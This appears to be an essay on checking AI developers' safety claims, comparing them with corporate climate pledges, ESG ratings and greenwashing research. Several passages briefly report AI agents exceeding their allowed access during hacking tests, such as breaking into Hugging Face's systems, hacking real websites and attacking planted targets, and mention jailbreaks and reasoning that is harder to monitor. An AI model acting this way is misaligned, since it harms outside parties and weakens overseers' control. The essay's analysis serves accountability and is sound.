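# What corporate sustainability disclosure teaches about verifying AI developers' safety claims

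## Safety claims by AI developers and what checking them requires

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Most of what the public knows about the dangers of these models comes from these frontier developers. A safety claim is a developer's public statement about a model's dangers or safeguards, or about the company's safety practices. Outsiders can rarely check these claims because the developer holds the evidence and decides who sees it.

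Companies in older industries have made similar claims about pollution, carbon and working conditions for about thirty years. Governments, investors and campaigners tried many remedies for false claims, and researchers later measured which remedies had produced true reports. No comparable research exists for AI yet, so the older research is worth studying closely.

### Where developers make their claims

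A frontier safety framework is a standing policy in which a developer lists the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "Critical Capability Levels", the levels at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A system card, published with each new model, describes the model's test results and safeguards.

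Risk reports are newer and broader. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) assesses all the company's models together, including those it runs only internally, and considers its safeguards as well as the models' abilities. It concludes that the models add a "very low but not negligible" amount to the risk that someone uses a known chemical or biological weapon to catastrophic effect. Anthropic expects to publish a new report every three to six months.

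OpenAI made a similar claim about hacking. In *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on September 1, the company announced that its next model, Astra, could find unknown security flaws and turn them into attacks on well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model it had placed at this "Critical" level. OpenAI nonetheless believed that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release", and it released the model two days later with a system card. These documents also include unfavorable findings. In its *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the system card, OpenAI admitted that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor for signs of bad behavior than its predecessor's.

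### What companies did before: ESG disclosure

ESG disclosure is a company's reporting on its environmental, social and governance performance. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, American investors and environmental groups formed a coalition, Ceres, to press companies for regular environmental reports. In the 1990s, campaigns against sweatshops brought similar pressure over working conditions. Companies also had reasons of their own to report voluntarily, since the figures might reassure customers and lenders and put off a law that demanded more.

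Four voluntary schemes shaped companies' sustainability reports. Ceres and the Tellus Institute, a research group in Boston, founded the Global Reporting Initiative (GRI) in 1997. Its standards set out, topic by topic, what a company should report about its effects on the world, from water use to workplace injuries. CDP, which began in London in 2000 as the Carbon Disclosure Project, asks companies about their emissions and climate plans through a questionnaire sent on behalf of investors. It grades the answers and gives an F to companies that do not respond.

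The Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures (TCFD) reversed the question by asking how climate change might damage the company. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, set it up in 2015. The task force published eleven recommended disclosures in 2017 and disbanded in 2023, when the International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) took over its work. The ISSB belongs to the same foundation as the board that writes accounting rules for most large economies outside the United States. It issued its first two standards in June 2023, which bind companies only where a government adopts them. None of the four schemes, as first designed, required a company to have anyone confirm that its answers were true.

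Greenwashing is the use of false, vague or selective claims to make a company or product look better for the environment than it is. The word dates from the 1980s, when the environmentalist Jay Westerveld applied it to hotels that asked guests to reuse their towels to help the planet, which also saved the hotels money on laundry. According to The Daily Upside, corporate climate pledges multiplied after the 2015 Paris Agreement, and regulators began to crack down as companies' promotional claims departed from the facts.

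Safety-washing, the AI counterpart of greenwashing, is when a company misleads people into thinking that its products are safe or that safety ranks high among its priorities. A company can do this without lying, for example by founding a safety team, publicizing it and giving it no power, or by picking a definition of safety that it already meets. In 2020, when developers offered the public little beyond lists of principles, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al.) already described accusations of "ethics washing".

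### Four kinds of claim

Claims differ in what could prove them wrong, and *Path to Astra* contains every kind that matters here. The table refers to an incident earlier in 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an outside company that hosts AI models. It also refers to jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to answer a request it should refuse.

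| Kind of claim | OpenAI's example | Typical sustainability counterpart | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about future conduct | The system card will give more detail on safeguard testing | "We will halve our emissions by 2020" | Waiting for the date, then looking |
| Statement about a practice | The company paused certain training for two weeks after the incident | "We inspect every supplier each year" | Internal records and interviews |
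| Measured result | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of jailbreak tests, against 59% for its predecessor | "We emitted 1.2 million tons of carbon dioxide" | Someone else repeating the measurement |
| Statement about what would otherwise have happened | The safeguards on OpenAI's public products at the time would have prevented the incident | "Our project saved this forest from logging" | No observation; only an argument about events that never took place |

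A measured result depends on every choice in the design of the test, even though it looks like the firmest of these claims. OpenAI also planted tempting targets in a simulated hacking exercise to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its assigned task. Astra's predecessor went after them in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI noted that these figures describe test conditions, without the usual cyber safeguards, and not normal use. Outsiders still have no way to know how Astra would respond to targets planted by someone other than OpenAI.

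Claims about what would have happened without a safeguard are harder to check. OpenAI bases its own on "retrospective testing". Any such test depends on a baseline estimate of that outcome, which the party making the claim usually chooses.

The broad verdicts in risk reports combine these kinds of claims. "Misuse risk is low" depends on measured results (how often the filters work), on practices (who has access without filters) and on a guess about what a would-be attacker could have done without the model. If one of these is wrong, the verdict may be wrong too, and readers can't tell from its wording which one is at fault.

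### What a check needs

Checking any claim requires a precise statement of it, criteria for judging it, access to evidence, a checker with reason to tell the truth, and a consequence if the claim fails.

A claim must first be precise, because nobody can test a statement that fits every possible observation. Brundage, Avin and colleagues built their proposals around "verifiable claims", which they define as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear". The checker also needs criteria, meaning a written standard for judging the claim. Without criteria, two honest checkers can look at the same facts and disagree. If the company writes the criteria itself, it can pass by writing them loosely.

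AI auditing currently falls shortest on access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, observe that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. When developers grant more access, they use one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication. The paper sorts audits into four levels by how much the auditor has to take on the company's word, similar to the accountants' distinction between limited and reasonable assurance. The best current practice reaches the lowest level. Only the highest level would allow an auditor to rule out serious deception by the company, and the paper considers the top two levels not yet feasible.

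Auditors also need an incentive to report bad news, but they have an incentive to withhold it when the company they audit picks them, pays them and can replace them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues call for disclosure of auditors' financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and terms of engagement that stop companies from seeking out auditors likely to give a favorable verdict.

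Finally, a claim found to be false must have consequences, such as a fine, a lost customer, a blocked release or an order to repair the fault. Brundage, Avin and colleagues concede in a footnote that the ability to verify claims would not be enough, because somebody must also align developers' incentives with the public interest.

### Why silence should give a company away

In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the "unraveling" argument, which holds that nobody needs to force companies to disclose anything.

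Suppose five developers each run the same safety test and score 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 out of 100. Only the developer knows its score until it publishes it. Customers pay more for a model they believe is safer. A developer can publish its score at no cost or keep quiet, but it cannot lie, because anyone can verify a published score.

If all five developers keep quiet, customers assume each has the average score, 60. The developers with 100 and 80 are better off publishing, so they do. Customers can then work out that the silent ones have 60, 40 or 20, and they lower their estimate to the new average, 40. The developer with 60 now gains by publishing too. That leaves two with an average of 30, so the developer with 40 also publishes. Customers can then infer that the last silent developer has a score of 20.

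This argument fails if customers can't verify scores, because every developer will then announce 100. Customers learn nothing from the announcements and go back to assuming 60, so a developer that really scored 100 gets no credit for the last 40 points. If those points were expensive to earn, it has a reason to stop earning them.

The argument also depends on customers treating silence as bad news. If they keep assuming 60 for any developer that says nothing, the developers with 40 and 20 benefit from keeping quiet. People do behave somewhat like this. In a laboratory version of the game, Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin found that players who received no number guessed too generously about what the other side was hiding, and that players with poor numbers took advantage of this.

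A modest cost of disclosure is enough to stop the process halfway. If having a score verified costs the equivalent of 15 points, the developer with 40 would lose 15 points to gain 10, so it stays silent, as does the developer at 20. For AI developers, much of the deterrent is the need for secrecy. A detailed account of a safeguard can help people get around it, and Anthropic blacked out parts of its February report for reasons of public safety. That may well be right, but it means readers cannot infer the worst from a gap, since a careful company would leave the same gap as one hiding bad results. A developer may also not have run the test, and if customers accept that excuse, it has some reason not to run it.

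Companies have withheld information in both AI and sustainability. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without a model card (Google's name for a system card), although it had committed at a summit in Seoul the year before to disclosing its models' capabilities, limitations and risk assessments. A spokesperson said on April 2 that the card was "forthcoming", but it had not appeared a week later. The Seoul commitments were voluntary and carried no penalty for missing them. In sustainability, pressure over false claims led companies to stop talking about their environmental efforts, a practice called "greenhushing" (Barrett, 2023, *Investors pushed back on greenwashing. Now they're confronting 'greenhushing'*). CDP's F grade, given to companies that don't disclose enough to be scored, is a small attempt to penalize silence.

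### One claim against the five requirements

Anthropic's February conclusion about chemical and biological weapons is a good test case because the company explained its reasoning in unusual detail. It argued roughly that a non-expert would need weeks or months of guidance to make such a weapon, and so would need a jailbreak that works on nearly any question and leaves the model's answers useful. Separate programs called classifiers monitor the conversation and block dangerous material. Anthropic knew of no public jailbreak of the required quality that had bypassed the classifiers since May 2025. It therefore judged the risk to be "very low but not negligible".

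Parts of this are precise. Anthropic had earlier predicted that such jailbreaks would be publicly available on no more than one day in every five to ten, and a determined outsider could count those days. The company also specified that its verdict covered both the risk its own models add and the risk if every developer behaved as it does. The verdict itself is less precise, and no event short of a catastrophe would clearly contradict it. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the next report, points out that nobody has a strict definition separating "very low" from "low" or "medium", which leaves the conclusion "kind of vibey".

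Anthropic set the criteria itself. It recommends that AI developers make "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, and it judged that it had made one. The standards for individual tests are firmer. In one trial, participants had two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards off scored 63%, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had set 2.8 times as the threshold for its stronger protections, and it applied them although the result was below that. But it did not repeat the trial for Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the report covered, and no written rule explains how a multiple of 2.5 supports the words "very low".

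In February Anthropic listed who could use its models without the bioweapons classifiers: a life sciences company with up to 10,000 exemptions, users on classified US government networks, and a few hundred others. The list left out roughly 50,000 contractors. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an account of Anthropic's August risk report, the classifiers did not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and converse with the models. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging that would have alerted anyone to the problem.

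Readers of the February report could not have discovered this, though an auditor with access to the raw traffic might have. When Anthropic finally searched the old conversations using one of its own models, it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from its own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards, and staff who read those 62 found no clearly concerning misuse. The harm therefore probably never happened, but the claim was still wrong, and Anthropic now rates its February risk as "low", one step above its original rating. The company also publishes case studies of misuse it has stopped, most recently in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), but readers cannot tell from these how many cases it missed.

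Anthropic pays outside hackers up to $45,000 for each new general-purpose jailbreak, which gives them an incentive to find faults, but they sign nondisclosure agreements and work against eight questions that Anthropic chose. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, used non-public material to review the February report's section on automated research. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's review had some independence, and Anthropic could have invited the same scrutiny of the weapons section in August. The trust that helps govern the company may request an outside review of these reports, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so. Anthropic had one of its own Claude models review part of the August draft, which took 24 minutes, and published the model's criticisms.

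Anthropic found the fault, fixed it and downgraded its own earlier verdict. Apart from some bad press, it faced only the consequences it chose. Its competitors have published nothing comparable about their own safeguards, as The Next Web observes, and have suffered no visible harm as a result. Unraveling stalls under these conditions. Outside pressure has been weak. Representative Greg Casar demanded information after a separate set of incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked real websites during testing, but a single member of Congress cannot compel a reply. A follow-up letter from his office lists questions the company had not fully answered, including which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs covered.

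### How to tell whether a check worked

The number of companies that sign up to a scheme, the length of their reports and readers' confidence in them can all rise while the reports stay false, so these increases don't show that the scheme works. A stricter test for a carbon registry, a factory inspection or an AI audit is whether an independent measurement showed that reports were true or that conduct improved.

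"Independent" means that someone other than the company and its usual checker did the measuring, using a method neither of them controlled. A researcher might put a sensor in a chimney that an auditor has already certified, or compare satellite images of a forest with the figures its owners reported. The question covers both accuracy and conduct because one can improve without the other. A factory can, for example, report its pollution accurately and go on polluting. Anthropic's August correction made its account more accurate, and switching the classifiers back on improved its conduct, but the evidence for both comes from Anthropic, so neither improvement has yet been independently confirmed.

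## Company emissions targets that expired in 2020

A large batch of corporate climate targets expired in 2020, giving the first good opportunity to check such promises. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 1,041 companies that had reported a target expiring that year to CDP. These companies' own operations produced 2.5 billion tons of greenhouse gases in 2020, about 5% of the world's emissions. No institution was clearly responsible for checking whether they had met their targets, though this should have been simple once the date had passed.

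### What became of the targets

Every year CDP asks companies whether they have an emissions target and how far they have got with it. The researchers kept only substantial targets, which ran for more than three years and covered over 80% of a company's direct emissions ("scope 1") or of the emissions from the energy it bought ("scope 2"). The average target was a cut of about 24%. They then sorted the companies by the last thing each had told CDP:

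- **Achieved (633 companies, 60.8%).** The company reported that it had met its target.
- **Failed (88 companies, 8.5%).** The company was still reporting on the target in 2021 and had not met it. A company with several targets counted as failed if it missed any of them.
- **Disappeared (320 companies, 30.7%).** The company stopped mentioning the target before the 2021 questionnaire, without ever having reported success.

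Jiang and colleagues left out companies that had quit CDP, so the 320 companies were still filling in the questionnaire but had stopped mentioning their targets.

Some of the vanished targets were absolute, meaning they promised a cut in total tons rather than in tons per unit of output or sales. The researchers compared these targets with the emissions the companies reported for 2020 and found that 63.2% would have been missed. If the same share held for all 320, about 200 more companies fell short, and the real failure rate was closer to 28% than 8.5%. This extrapolation is rough because the calculation wasn't possible for the other kind of target.

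Some companies had a good reason to drop a target because they had replaced it with a stricter one for a later year. As a group, companies whose targets disappeared cut their emissions about as much as companies that met theirs, though they had more often been behind schedule in earlier years. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15% of these companies stopped reporting on their targets in 2020. In the energy industry, only two companies reported missing their targets, while about 39% let theirs disappear.

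All of these figures come from the companies. A target counts as achieved if the company told CDP it was, and the researchers also used CDP emissions data to check that companies that met their targets had cut emissions more than those that missed them, so the 633 successes have no independent confirmation. Companies with 2020 targets were also larger than other CDP respondents and had better environmental records, so the typical company may well do worse.

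### Promising paid and candor didn't

Twelve companies issued press releases about the outcome of their targets, and all twelve had met them. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 failures. Of these, 26 acknowledged the miss, but only 16 did so in plain words such as "failed" or "missed". In the other ten, readers had to compare the target with the result to see that it had been missed.

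Journalists rarely reported how the targets turned out. The press covered 48 of the companies that met their targets, three that missed them (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear) and none of the targets that companies had stopped reporting on. All three companies had already admitted the miss in their own reports.

Jiang and colleagues looked for a penalty by comparing changes at companies that missed their targets with changes over the same period at companies that met them, which cancels out anything that affected both groups equally. They examined environmental proposals from shareholders, the tone of press coverage, and environmental scores from the rating agencies MSCI and Asset4. They also tested whether share prices moved when the results came out. They found no significant penalty, except that MSCI gave lower scores to companies that had missed unambitious targets. With only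 88 failures, they could have missed a small penalty but should have detected a large one.

The researchers also tested some innocent explanations. Investors might have priced in the failures years earlier, or forgiven companies that had set ambitious targets or suffered in the pandemic. Emissions might not matter much in some industries. None of these explained the result.

Announcing a target did bring better press and higher scores from both agencies, though share prices didn't move. A company could therefore benefit from announcing a target without facing any measurable penalty for missing it.

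Companies that admitted missing their targets may have done worse than those that said nothing. Around the time of the headlines, Kraft Heinz's shares fell 5.8% and FedEx's fell 4.2%, relative to what the market's movement would predict, and both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. These are only two cases, and other news may have moved the shares. Still, to a manager who expects to miss a target, it looks safer to stop mentioning it and announce a new one for 2030 than to admit the miss.

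Under the unraveling argument, readers should assume the worst about a company that doesn't disclose its results. They didn't here, probably because so few people noticed. A missing test score is obvious when competitors publish theirs, but only someone who remembers a target from 2014 would notice that a report leaves it out. Jiang and colleagues recommend fixed dates for announcing results, as companies have for earnings, and organizations to track old targets. They also found that companies that set their first targets later tended to have worse environmental performance, which would make sense if companies had learned that they wouldn't be penalized for missing a target.

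### More targets vanished where disclosure was mandatory

In countries that required companies to disclose environmental information, 256 of 750 companies (34%) stopped reporting on their targets, compared with 64 of 291 (22%) elsewhere. Companies under mandatory disclosure were also less likely to report meeting their targets (57% compared with 71%).

Jiang and colleagues offer two explanations for the lower success rate in countries with disclosure rules. Companies there may face more pressure to meet their targets, which makes a public miss more damaging and gives them more reason to drop a target early. Alternatively, companies in countries without such rules may claim success more loosely, in which case the lower rate is the more accurate one. The data don't show which explanation is right, and the two groups of countries differ in many other ways.

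Neither explanation means that disclosure rules do harm. A general duty to disclose environmental information does not necessarily require a company to say what happened to an old target. A rule meant to stop targets from vanishing would have to require companies to report on each one every year until its date had passed. Media attention may also help, since fewer targets vanished in countries with a freer press and among companies whose emissions the media covered more often, though this too is only a correlation.

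### Targets for 2030 and 2050

Companies have since set targets with much later deadlines. In a sample of 1,972 large companies, the number with a long-term net-zero target, usually for 2050, rose from 70 in 2019 to 1,236 in 2024. It is too early to know whether companies will meet these targets, so Dietz and Hastreiter (2026), in *Corporate net zero targets*, asked whether companies changed their behavior after setting them. They matched companies that adopted a target with similar ones that had not, and compared the two groups before and after adoption.

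Dietz and Hastreiter found little evidence of large or immediate cuts in emissions. Most estimates pointed downward but were too imprecise to rule out no effect. Companies with targets did improve some of the more demanding parts of their climate planning, often starting shortly before they announced the target. Companies without targets caught up on basic management practices. Dietz and Hastreiter conclude that the targets are "neither purely symbolic nor immediately transformative". Their emissions evidence is somewhat better than companies' answers to CDP alone, because for about 200 companies they used figures that an outside group had calculated from public data by a single method.

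The next deadline is 2030. In *Emission Impossible*, a 2026 report for the Conference Board, an American business research group, Jones found that 58% of S&P 500 companies with a target for direct emissions reported that these emissions had stayed flat or risen since 2021. For targets on emissions from suppliers and customers, the figure was 62%. These companies could still meet their targets, since cuts can come late. But only 24% of the sustainability executives polled were confident about most of their goals, and 55% named cost or competing uses of capital as a likely reason to change or delay one. Many of these companies will soon face the same choice as those whose targets expired in 2020.

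### Promises that AI developers made to governments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, and others joined later. The commitments included testing models for security risks before release and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored the companies on these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

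These scores are hard to interpret. The scorers had only public information, which they found often left a company's actions highly uncertain. Apple's 13% could mean that it did little or that it disclosed little. Much of the commitments' wording was also too vague to show what would count as keeping them. The White House set up no mechanism to monitor the companies or to tell the public what they had done. In this respect the commitments were weaker than the climate targets, because CDP at least asked every company the same question each year.

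At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Anyone can check whether a document exists. In early 2026, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, counted twelve companies with a framework, so at least four of the original sixteen had published nothing that qualified. People also noticed that Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro was late because they knew which document to look for. Outsiders have nothing comparable to look for when a company promises to protect its model weights.

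### Frameworks that change

Safety frameworks contain more specific promises than these government commitments, but developers write the frameworks and can rewrite them. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that "keep risks below acceptable levels". The policy grouped safeguards into numbered levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models.

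The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records changes to the company's promises. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full assessments of its models from three months to six, because three months had left staff too little time to improve their tests. In March 2025 it withdrew a promise to define the tests for each level by the time it had built models at the level below. In May 2025 it narrowed its level 3 security standard to exclude model theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards that month, so both 2025 changes came just before the original promises would have taken effect. Its reasons may have been sound (it argued, for instance, that theft by insiders added little to the risk at that level), but the timing would also fit a company trying to avoid breaking its promises.

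Anthropic made the largest change on February 24, 2026, when it removed its commitment to hold back models that lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its announcement. It had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the thresholds had not persuaded governments or competitors to act. American politics had turned against regulation. One company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards required at later levels, and Anthropic did not want to define those levels loosely just to pass them easily. In the new policy, Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace of development.

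Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to accept it. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and the promise had long contained an exception. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", but the second version extended it to any case where a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They also accept Anthropic's point that a burdensome promise gives a company a reason not to admit that a model has crossed a threshold. They prefer an honest statement of what the company will do, although they worry that other developers will weaken their own promises and offer nothing in return.

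In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the new version leaves "almost no meaningful commitments at all" about releases, because Anthropic promises a good argument for safety and then judges that argument itself. This is a stronger objection than saying that Anthropic broke its word. Anthropic still promises a delay in some cases, for example if it has a very advanced model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, but it also judges whether those conditions hold.

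Nine months later, Anthropic halted the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security work could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on November 30 in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. According to Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, the delay will last six weeks, and chief executive Dario Amodei may extend it if he is not satisfied with progress by January. A company may therefore pause without having promised to, but the only test for ending this pause is whether Anthropic is satisfied.

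OpenAI loosened its limits on releasing risky models in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It had previously ruled out releasing any model it rated above "medium risk", but now said it would consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable safeguards, and even "critical risk" ones if a competitor had already released something similar. It also moved the risk of AI persuasion out of its framework and into its terms of service. Companies that write their own criteria can disagree even about which dangers to include, and that September Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to the framework it had first published in May 2024.

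OpenAI's highest threshold first mattered on August 7, 2026, when the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra. It had promised to require safeguards for any such model even during development, whether or not it planned a release. On August 18, the company said it was rewriting its safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI was revising its rules just as the strictest of them came into use, about two weeks before it released Astra, though rules written before such models existed may well need rewriting.

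### Six promises, followed up

Anthropic's 2026 policy introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated public goals that the company calls nonbinding but promises to grade itself on openly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording, deadline and outcome of each old goal, so a small-scale follow-up like the one on the 2020 targets is possible. The table adds three standing promises from the safety frameworks.

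| Promise | Due | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: find jailbreaks of its weapons filters at least as well as all its paid outside hackers combined | January 1, 2027 | Declared complete on October 6, 2026 | Kept, by its own test |
| Anthropic: list the components and costs of an extremely secure working environment | May 15, 2026 | Postponed to September 30, ten days before the deadline; later "broadly achieved" | Changed openly |
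| Anthropic: check training data against Claude's published constitution and thoroughly test its own safety arguments | October 1, 2026 | Retired on October 19; the company had tested less than it intended | Missed in part |
| Anthropic: no training or release of catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards | Standing, from 2023 | Removed in February 2026, with reasons | Changed openly |
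| Anthropic: treat help with nuclear and radiological weapons as a danger that calls for safeguards | Standing, until 2026 | Missing from the February 2026 version, with no reason given | Dropped silently |
| OpenAI: release no model above "medium risk" | Standing, until 2025 | Replaced in April 2025 by conditional permission | Changed openly |

Six promises picked to show the range of outcomes can't give a success rate, but they show how much the reported outcomes depend on who judges them. For the jailbreak goal, Anthropic compared an automated system with its outside hackers on eight questions and three generations of filters. The system beat the best human entry in 23 of the 24 combinations and tied in the other. It took a day or two, while the hackers had weeks or months. The result is impressive, but Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the outcome itself. Until it publishes the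 details, as it plans to, this success has the same standing as the 633 successes that companies reported to CDP.

A promise can also be almost impossible to break. Anthropic promised to write an internal report on how long it keeps customers' data, and then either publish a new goal or announce that it would not set one. It finished the report three days early and announced in May that it would not set a goal. The announcement was candid, but outsiders cannot read the report, and either decision would have kept the promise.

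Small edits to commitments also deserve attention. Anthropic had promised to update Claude's public constitution within 90 days of relevant internal changes. In July 2026 it "clarified" that the 90 days begin when it deploys a model trained on the changed version. Since deployment comes after the change, the public may now wait longer to see the change.

The one silent removal in the table does not appear in Anthropic's log. Williams and Freund found it by comparing the new policy with the old, much as Jiang and colleagues found vanished targets by comparing each year's answers with the previous year's. A company chooses which changes to record in its log, so anyone who relies on the log alone will undercount silent removals. About a dozen frameworks exist, so a few patient readers could compare every version of each, which would be hard to do for a thousand companies' climate targets.

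### When a developer may fairly change a promise

Freezing these policies would be a mistake, because developers write them about models that don't exist yet. Jones distinguishes three kinds of change to a climate target, which also fit AI promises well. A technical recalibration changes how a company measures something but keeps the target equally ambitious. A feasibility reset changes the date, scope or level because the original assumptions no longer hold. A strategic retreat lowers or abandons the goal without a credible replacement.

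Companies will naturally describe a retreat as one of the other two, so outsiders can't rely on the label. A fair revision usually comes before the deadline. The company keeps the old wording public, gives a reason that others could test, and replaces the old promise with one it could still fail to meet. In its current roadmap, Anthropic (2026) adds a useful standard by undertaking to avoid weakening goals just because it "simply can't execute".

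The postponed security project passes comfortably, because Anthropic announced the delay in advance, explained that it had moved staff to broader security improvements, and kept a firm date for the goal. The retired constitution goal is more doubtful. Anthropic explained that its check of the training data had found nothing its other reviews had missed, which is a fair reason to stop checking, but it announced this 18 days after the deadline and set no new goal. The February rewrite is best described as a feasibility reset that includes a partial retreat. Anthropic was open about the change and made it before the hardest requirements took effect, but it replaced a promise to hold a model back with a promise to make a strong argument, which is much harder to break.

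For now, developers decide whether a revision is fair. Anthropic's board approves changes to its policy after consulting the company's trust, and the policy's yearly outside review checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the results were good. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei called for outside evaluators with "employee-like access" who could verify that developers keep their commitments. In the same article, Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that such evaluators can't change a company's behavior on their own, and that companies must also be required to fix what the evaluators find. Anthropic has promised a proposal by December 15, 2026, on how governments can support these evaluators. By January 15, 2027, it is due to publish either a proposal on controlling the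 pace of AI development or its reasons for deciding against one.

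## ESG ratings that disagree

MSCI and Asset4, the two agencies that gave companies higher scores for announcing emissions targets, sell ESG ratings. An ESG rating condenses hundreds of facts about a company into one score, so an investor with shares in a thousand companies doesn't have to read a thousand reports. Agencies disagree so much that one can put a company in its top tenth while others put it below average, so their yearly reviews of every company may not provide the outside check that corporate promises lack.

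### How a rater builds a score

A rating agency chooses which attributes of a company to rate, such as water use, labor practices or lobbying. It picks indicators to measure each attribute and takes much of the data from the company's own disclosures. Then it gives each attribute a weight and adds up the results.

Take two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, and two raters who score everything from 0 to 10. Rater One looks at labor practices, which it measures by staff turnover, and at carbon emissions. Alder gets 9 for labor and 6 for emissions, and Birch gets 4 and 7. With equal weights, Alder wins by 7.5 to 5.5. Rater Two can reverse that order by changing any one of the three choices:

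| What Rater Two does differently | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Measures labor practices by lawsuits from workers (Alder 3, Birch 8) | 4.5 | 7.5 |
| Adds lobbying as a third attribute (Alder 1, Birch 9) | 5.3 | 6.7 |
| Gives emissions 90% of the weight | 6.3 | 6.7 |

If the raters differ only over weights, they can resolve their disagreement by agreeing on a formula, but that doesn't work if one measures labor practices by counting lawsuits and the other by counting resignations. In this example, they would still rank the two companies in opposite order under any shared formula that gave labor practices more than a sixth of the weight.

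### Most of the disagreement is about measurement

In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) measured how much each choice matters. They compared six large raters' scores for the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 means that two raters' scores move in perfect step and 0 means that they are unrelated. Different agencies' credit ratings, which estimate how likely a borrower is to default, correlate at about 0.99.

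The researchers sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories and calculated each rater's score for each company in each category. They then estimated the weights that best reproduced each rater's published ratings. Using these scores and weights, they attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement, 38% to scope (which attributes a rater includes) and only 6% to weights. The split depends partly on how the indicators are sorted, since raters almost never use identical ones, but a second way of sorting them gave consistent results.

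Some of the differences in measurement are hard to excuse. Public records show whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board, yet raters' scores on this correlated at only 0.59. Sustainalytics' and Moody's scores on lobbying were negatively correlated, so companies that did well with one tended to do badly with the other.

Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which a company that scores well with a rater in one category tends to score well with that rater in the others, as if the analysts had let an overall impression of the company influence the category scores. Investors, not the rated companies, pay for ESG ratings, so conflicts of interest are a less likely explanation for the disagreement than they would be for auditors.

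Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022) found that ESG raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more. When a company publishes almost nothing, raters have little to interpret and may fall back on similar assumptions about its industry. Once it publishes its accident rate, one rater may compare that with competitors' rates, another may compare it with last year's, and a third may give more weight to the company's safety policy. More disclosure brings agreement only if raters already agree on how to judge it, so a check needs agreed criteria as well as evidence.

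### Who counts as a greenwasher

The disagreement carries over into research on greenwashing. In *Same Firms, Different Verdicts*, Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki (2026) studied 200 large European companies in carbon-heavy industries. They scored each company on how well it disclosed and on how little carbon it emitted per euro of revenue, relative to others in its sector. They classed a company as a greenwasher if its disclosure score exceeded its emissions score, and treated a larger gap as more greenwashing.

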